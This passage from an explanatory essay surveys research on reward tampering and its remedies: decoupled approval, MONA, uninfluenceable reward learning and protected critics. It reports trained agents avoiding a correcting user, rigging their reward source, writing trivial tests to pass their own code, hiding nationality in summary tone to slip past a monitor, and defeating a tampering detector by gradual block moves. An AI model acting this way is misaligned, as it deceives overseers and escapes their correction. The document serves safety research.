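Value reinforcement learning would forbid both tricks if all its candidate utility functions gave unopened documents a 0, because the sensors would show a 1 instead.

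### Foresight and correction

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examine when an agent will keep its own goals. Their example is a chess agent that finds a bug in its text interface and can send a command that sets its utility to 1 forever. The agent will send the command if it judges the future by whatever utility function it will have at that point. If it judges by its current function, it won't send the command as long as it foresees that doing so would make it stop trying to win. If it ignores the effects of changing itself, it may send the command by accident, because it sees no difference between sending it and not. Hibbard had shown that an agent using its current utility function has at least one best plan in which it doesn't modify itself. Everitt and colleagues proved that if the agent also foresees the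 effects of modifying itself, this is true of essentially every best plan.

An agent's ability to foresee changes to its reward function becomes a problem when the current function is wrong. The later work on reward tampering illustrates this with a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially favours rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the settings itself. An ordinary agent changes them so that rocks and diamonds both give reward, then collects both. An agent that evaluates plans with its current function and foresees changes leaves the settings alone but avoids the user, because a correction would stop it from collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its function will never change neither alters the settings nor avoids the user, so the user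 can correct it.

The same ignorance that made the chess agent prone to accidents therefore makes this agent correctable. But this agent won't protect its reward function from accidents, and it may make a later goal impossible. For example, an assistant that gets no credit for keeping old documents might delete them the day before the company asks for them.

These results assume that nobody else reacts to the contents of the reward program. If customers could inspect the program and trusted the assistant more when it looked generous, the assistant would have a reason to edit it. The results also assume that rewards depend on the state of the world. For an agent that foresees changes to the program, they further assume that those changes don't reveal anything useful about how the world works.

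When the program reads beliefs, it must also interpret them correctly. In a neural network, a belief is a pattern of numbers, and further training could change what the pattern for "I opened the document" means. An agent that foresees this may try to keep its current model, even if a new one would be more accurate. The agent might also find beliefs that the program misreads. The assistant in the bottom row of the table opens documents because the program rewards that. The company wanted correct answers, but this assistant could open every document and ignore its contents.

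### A test with trained agents

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) implements the idea of judging by current values in a reinforcement learning agent. When the agent has a new experience whose reward it didn't expect, it runs two short simulations of its own training, one with the experience and one without. It then scores the two resulting policies with its current estimates of reward and value. The agent discards the experience if learning from it would lead to a lower score.

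In the paper's version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. An agent that learned from this changed reward would start pushing rocks. Pushing rocks is still bad by the agent's current estimates, so it discards the experience. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each, the method did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents exploited the flaws in the observed reward.

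The check has to look far enough ahead. Comparing the agent before and after a single training step was unreliable, because by the time its behaviour changes, its value estimates already favour the new behaviour. The agent also needs some initial experience without any exploits, because if its early estimates favour the wrong behaviour, the check will preserve that error. In one grid world, 300 steps of such experience were enough, but without any, the method did no better than ordinary training.

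Opryshko and colleagues proved that if the estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of the true return, the agent will reject any experience that would reduce the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$. With an error of 5 points, it could still accept experiences that each reduce the return by up to 10 points, and the theorem doesn't limit the total loss. A simpler method, which stopped updating the reward estimates after the initial training and skipped the check, matched the agent trained on true rewards in five of the seven tasks. The check matters most when the initial estimates contain errors, but it made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower on the simulated robots.

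One of the grid worlds tests whether the agent will tamper with its inputs. The agent has to water tomatoes, but if it steps into a bucket, every square looks like a watered tomato. The method worked here only when the agent scored its simulated futures with a model that tracked the real tomatoes, and the researchers had to supply that model.

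## Can the source of a learned reward be kept beyond the learner's influence?

People often keep correcting a learner's goals while it works. The company might tell the assistant to ask a manager whether users want quick answers or thorough ones, and to redefine success according to the reply. But the assistant can choose which manager to ask, and whether to ask at all. If it can score well more easily with quick answers, it has a reason to ask a manager who will say that users want them.

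*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem using the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and treats the first answer as final. Becoming a banker would bring a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor a reward of 1, because banking is easier to succeed in. How much the child can influence its own goal depends on what the parents would say.

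| What the parents would say | What the child changes by choosing whom to ask | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The same career, with banker and doctor equally likely | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Either career with equal probability, independently of each other | Possibly the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | The answer | Riggable |

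A learning process is *riggable* if the learner's behaviour can change which reward function it will end up with on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, so that the learner's history $h$ matters only as evidence about which world $\nu$ it is in:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\nu} P(R \mid \nu)\,P(\nu \mid h)$$

Rigging can make a learner act against every goal it is considering. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whichever career is right. In the riggable case the child still asks her, because it would get 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 after asking its father. Yet asking the father would have left it better off by 1 under both the banker's reward and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues proved that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. They also proved that for every riggable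 process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads to such a sacrifice.

An unriggable process can still lead to very bad behavior. In one chess example, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. White's victory is still the goal half the time, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and loses on purpose.

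Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The main theorem is a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, perhaps over a larger set of possible worlds, with the same predictions and the same expected reward functions. The two therefore lead to the same best behaviour. However, the equivalent process may use reward functions that nobody intended. For the parents who answer independently, one equivalent process averages the banker's and doctor's rewards when the parents disagree. When both say "banker", it uses one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. After one parent says "banker", the expected reward function is still the plain banker's reward, but neither parent intended either of these combinations.

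Armstrong and colleagues also ran the example in a small grid, where money was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, and the agent knew it. But until it asked, it gave each career's rewards half weight, so it took the money without asking and calculated its reward as 4.9, when by the parents' standard it had earned −0.1.

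The proposed remedy is to define the reward by what would have happened under a fixed default policy, much as a counterfactual oracle predicts a world in which nobody reads its answer. In the grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so the reward depended on what she would have said. An agent with this definition took the stethoscope and earned 0.9. When the parents answered independently, it walked to the mother and averaged 5.0, while the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. The ordinary agent expected 5.2 but averaged 2.45 by the mother's standard. That comparison assumes the mother is right, and designers would have to make that kind of judgment beforehand.

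They would also have to define "asking" and "parent" in terms the agent can't reinterpret. Worse, Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A company that wants to keep correcting its assistant would therefore have to either give up the guarantee or decide in advance what every correction may depend on.

### Asking about an action the learner didn't take

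*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) keeps human feedback but changes what people are asked to judge. A supervisor gives each action an *approval* score for how desirable it is overall, including its long-term effects. The learner therefore only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step.

Normally the supervisor scores the action the learner has just taken, so an action that tampers with the scoring can raise its own score. With *decoupled approval*, the learner draws two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one and asks the supervisor to score the other, and training changes only the probability of the scored action.

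Suppose the assistant opens the document half the time and edits the score log the other half. The supervisor gives opening the document a 1 and editing the log a 0, but each edit adds 10 to the next score.

| Action that training adjusts | Average score if the assistant asks about the action it took | Average score with decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Open the document | 1 | 6 |
| Edit the log | 10 | 5 |

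Under decoupled approval, the assistant edits the log half the time whichever action it asks about, so tampering raises the average score of each action by 5. Opening the document still scores 1 point higher than editing the log.

The general proof takes one line. Let $k$ be the action the learner asks about, $\delta(k)$ its true approval and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. The average policy-gradient update is

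$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]$$

The second term splits into two factors because $c$ depends on the action carried out, which the learner drew independently of $k$. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. The average update is therefore the same as if nobody could tamper. A single update can still be wrong, as when the assistant edits the log while asking about editing the log, but these errors cancel out over many updates. This works even if the supervisor doesn't notice any tampering.

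The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every score. Uesato and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic. Their counterexample is a *self-aggrandizing* action, which raises the score only when the question is about that action. Suppose editing the log added 10 only to the score for editing the log, and the assistant did this with probability $p$. Editing would then score $10p$ on average, compared with 1 for opening the document, so training would discourage editing while $p$ was below 0.1 but reinforce it once $p$ rose above 0.1.

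Uesato and colleagues tested the idea in a 3D world where an agent collects apples. Scores reach the agent through pairs of blocks whose distance apart encodes a number, so the agent can change its score by pushing a block. Here are the main results from one task:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
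| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that about 6% of episodes contain accidental bumps, so decoupled approval seems to have removed the deliberate tampering. The two approval rows use policy gradients. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%, still about double the accidental rate. The detector had caught an earlier agent almost every time, but the agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes.

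Each result averages only two runs, but the differences are large. A bigger limitation is that the "supervisor" was a network already trained on the true rewards, so its approval was nearly perfect. Human supervisors would have to judge actions whose results they never see, and they could be wrong even without any tampering. A supervisor who likes the stock sentence will give it high approval whether or not the assistant writes it in the answer it sends.

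### MONA: planning only with the overseer's foresight

Most of the fall in tampering came before decoupling, when the agents stopped planning for later rewards. They still moved a block if they came across one, but they no longer went looking for blocks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, made this short-sightedness the main safeguard. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at step $i$ with all the rewards that follow it, while MONA credits it only with its immediate reward $r^I$ and an overseer's approval $r^A$:

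$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i$$

The overseer judges how useful each action seems for the rest of the task. An agent can therefore learn a long plan, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues used influence diagrams to prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent therefore has no reason to set up a trick now that would raise its reward later.

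In their programming environment, a language model first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code that was scored on those tests. The reward for the tests depended mainly on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the problem. After about 500 updates, the model trained in the ordinary way had learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The setup is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told both models to act as bad programmers so that they would have room to improve during training.

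In the second environment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from that summary alone. By design, nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The model given ordinary training scored higher, although a second model checking its summaries for mentions of nationality found almost none. The summaries conveyed nationality through their tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

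A grid called Camera Dropbox tested longer plans. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera sees it and ends the episode. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and collect two rewards. In the released results for the neural-network version, ordinary agents did this 91.5% of the time. MONA agents never did, and they completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. MONA also retrained an agent that began by always blocking the camera, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

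### What MONA costs and where it fails

An agent trained with MONA doesn't learn plans whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought it was a mistake until they saw how the game went. An overseer would probably have given it low approval, so MONA would have trained the program not to play it. In theory, the amount of performance lost depends entirely on the overseer. If approval equals the future return under the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy, and if it equals the future return under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think people can still detect and fix most reward hacking in them.

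The overseer must judge an action's likely results without checking its actual results. In another loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and that decision was used as approval. The model being trained soon learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. Asking a better forecaster could cause the same problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden hints and forecast a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was good.

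MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step. In the programming environment, a model could write code that lists the expected answer to each test. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue in a blog post, also titled *MONA*, that such tricks are easier to detect and usually less harmful, and that designers can limit the damage by keeping steps small. They also accept that a harmful plan might happen to look good at every step, or that a model might decide, by reasoning while it works, to commit its future self to a plan. MONA allows such reasoning without rewarding it.

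A reader of the post objected that training would produce actions that look good to the judges but accomplish nothing. One reply was that an overseer who carelessly approves a wrong click will usually approve going back afterwards, so the agent would be slow but not useless. Another was that a person is easier to fool about the result of a week's work than about one step. Both replies are plausible for weak agents and attentive overseers, but neither covers an overseer who makes the same mistake every time, as the assistant's grader does.

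The published tests leave much of this unresolved. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction, expecting ordinary training to teach its two bidders to collude. The bidders tried colluding but always went back to competing, so there was no lasting misbehaviour for MONA to prevent. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect approval in that grid with approval learned from examples. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything may not be competent enough to cheat, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

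### Why Demski wants to protect the predictor

Approval and value estimates both rely on a predictor of which actions will turn out well. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Abram Demski argues that a system may have to protect this predictor from its own pursuit of reward.

The argument starts from a difference between learning to predict and learning to act. When a forecaster predicts rain and the day is sunny, the error shows which way to adjust the forecast. When an assistant writes a long answer and gets 0.6, the score doesn't show whether a short answer would have done better, and it may not show which earlier actions mattered. Demski calls this the *gradient gap*. The usual way to close it is to train a predictor, often called a *critic*, to estimate how well things are going by learning from its errors, and then to train the part that acts, the *actor*, on the critic's estimates.

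The critic has to learn only from its prediction errors, because the actor is trained to make the critic's estimate as high as possible. If the actor's training could also change the critic, the easiest way to raise the estimate would be to make the critic predict a perfect score for everything. The system would then reproduce its reward directly, by predicting it.

Demski's warning comes from *classifier systems*, which the computer scientist John Holland began working on in the 1970s. In these systems, many small rules paid one another for their help. Under the *bucket-brigade* algorithm, a rule that produced a good output received money and passed some of it back to the rule that had activated it. Suppose one rule finds the right document and activates another, which writes an answer and earns 10. The writing rule keeps 5 and passes back 5. But a third rule could activate the writing rule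 without finding anything, and collect the 5 whenever the answer happened to be good. Researchers found such parasites hard to eliminate. When the parts of a system control how credit is shared, some of them can collect it without contributing.

Demski considers some exceptions that learn without a critic, a separate predictor of reward. Policy-gradient methods can reinforce every action that came before a reward and rely on mistakes in assigning credit to average out. This works only if the learner keeps returning to similar situations, which in real life could take longer than the universe will last. Evolution selects genes directly through reproduction, but this requires organisms to die.

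Demski is unhappy with the conclusion and calls the post "slightly crazy". Using two learning systems where one might do seems inelegant. There are also practical reasons to let goals influence the predictor. It has limited computing power and should spend it on things that matter, but deciding what matters means judging what is useful, which allows the pursuit of reward to influence the predictor again. Finally, an agent that pursues its goals wholeheartedly may try to change the protected predictor too. Demski says that if the agent "breaks free", it destroys the structure that made it an agent. The division might therefore last only as long as the acting part can't, or doesn't want to, rewrite the rest of the system.

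Training the critic for accuracy also isn't enough if its forecasts change what happens. As with other forecasters, designers who keep the critic with the smallest total error may select one that steers the actor into predictable situations.

### Which link does each design remove?

The loop can arise only if the learner models its own outputs, those outputs affect its data, models are kept for fitting that data, and the reward is a signal in the data. Each design acts on a different one of these conditions, and the stock sentence is a useful test of how much it helps.

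| Design | What it removes | What happens to the stock sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Uninfluenceable reward learning | The reward as a signal the learner can alter | It loses its value if the designers defined success as correctness, but not if they defined it as the raters' approval |
| Decoupled approval | The executed action's effect on its own training score | It stays if the supervisor likes it |
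| MONA | Credit for later data and rewards that an action brings about | It stays if the overseer likes it |
| Protected predictor | The reward's influence on what the system predicts | It stays, and the critic correctly predicts a high score for it |

Uninfluenceable learning removes the fourth link but requires the most from its designers. Decoupled approval and MONA weaken the second link but still let the assistant affect the world. Demski's division leaves all four links in place, because the predictor is still selected for fitting data that the actor helped produce. It does prevent a system from choosing its beliefs for the reward they bring. None of these designs stops the learner from modelling itself.

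Some of these methods could work together. MONA leaves an agent with a reason to tamper with the approval of its current action, and decoupling would remove that reason wherever tampering raises all scores equally. Neither would help an overseer who can't tell from an answer whether the assistant opened the document. The company could show the overseer the log of opened documents, but the assistant could then fake an entry before it answers. Under MONA, the fake entry would earn no credit from the approval of the answer, because faking the entry and answering are separate steps.
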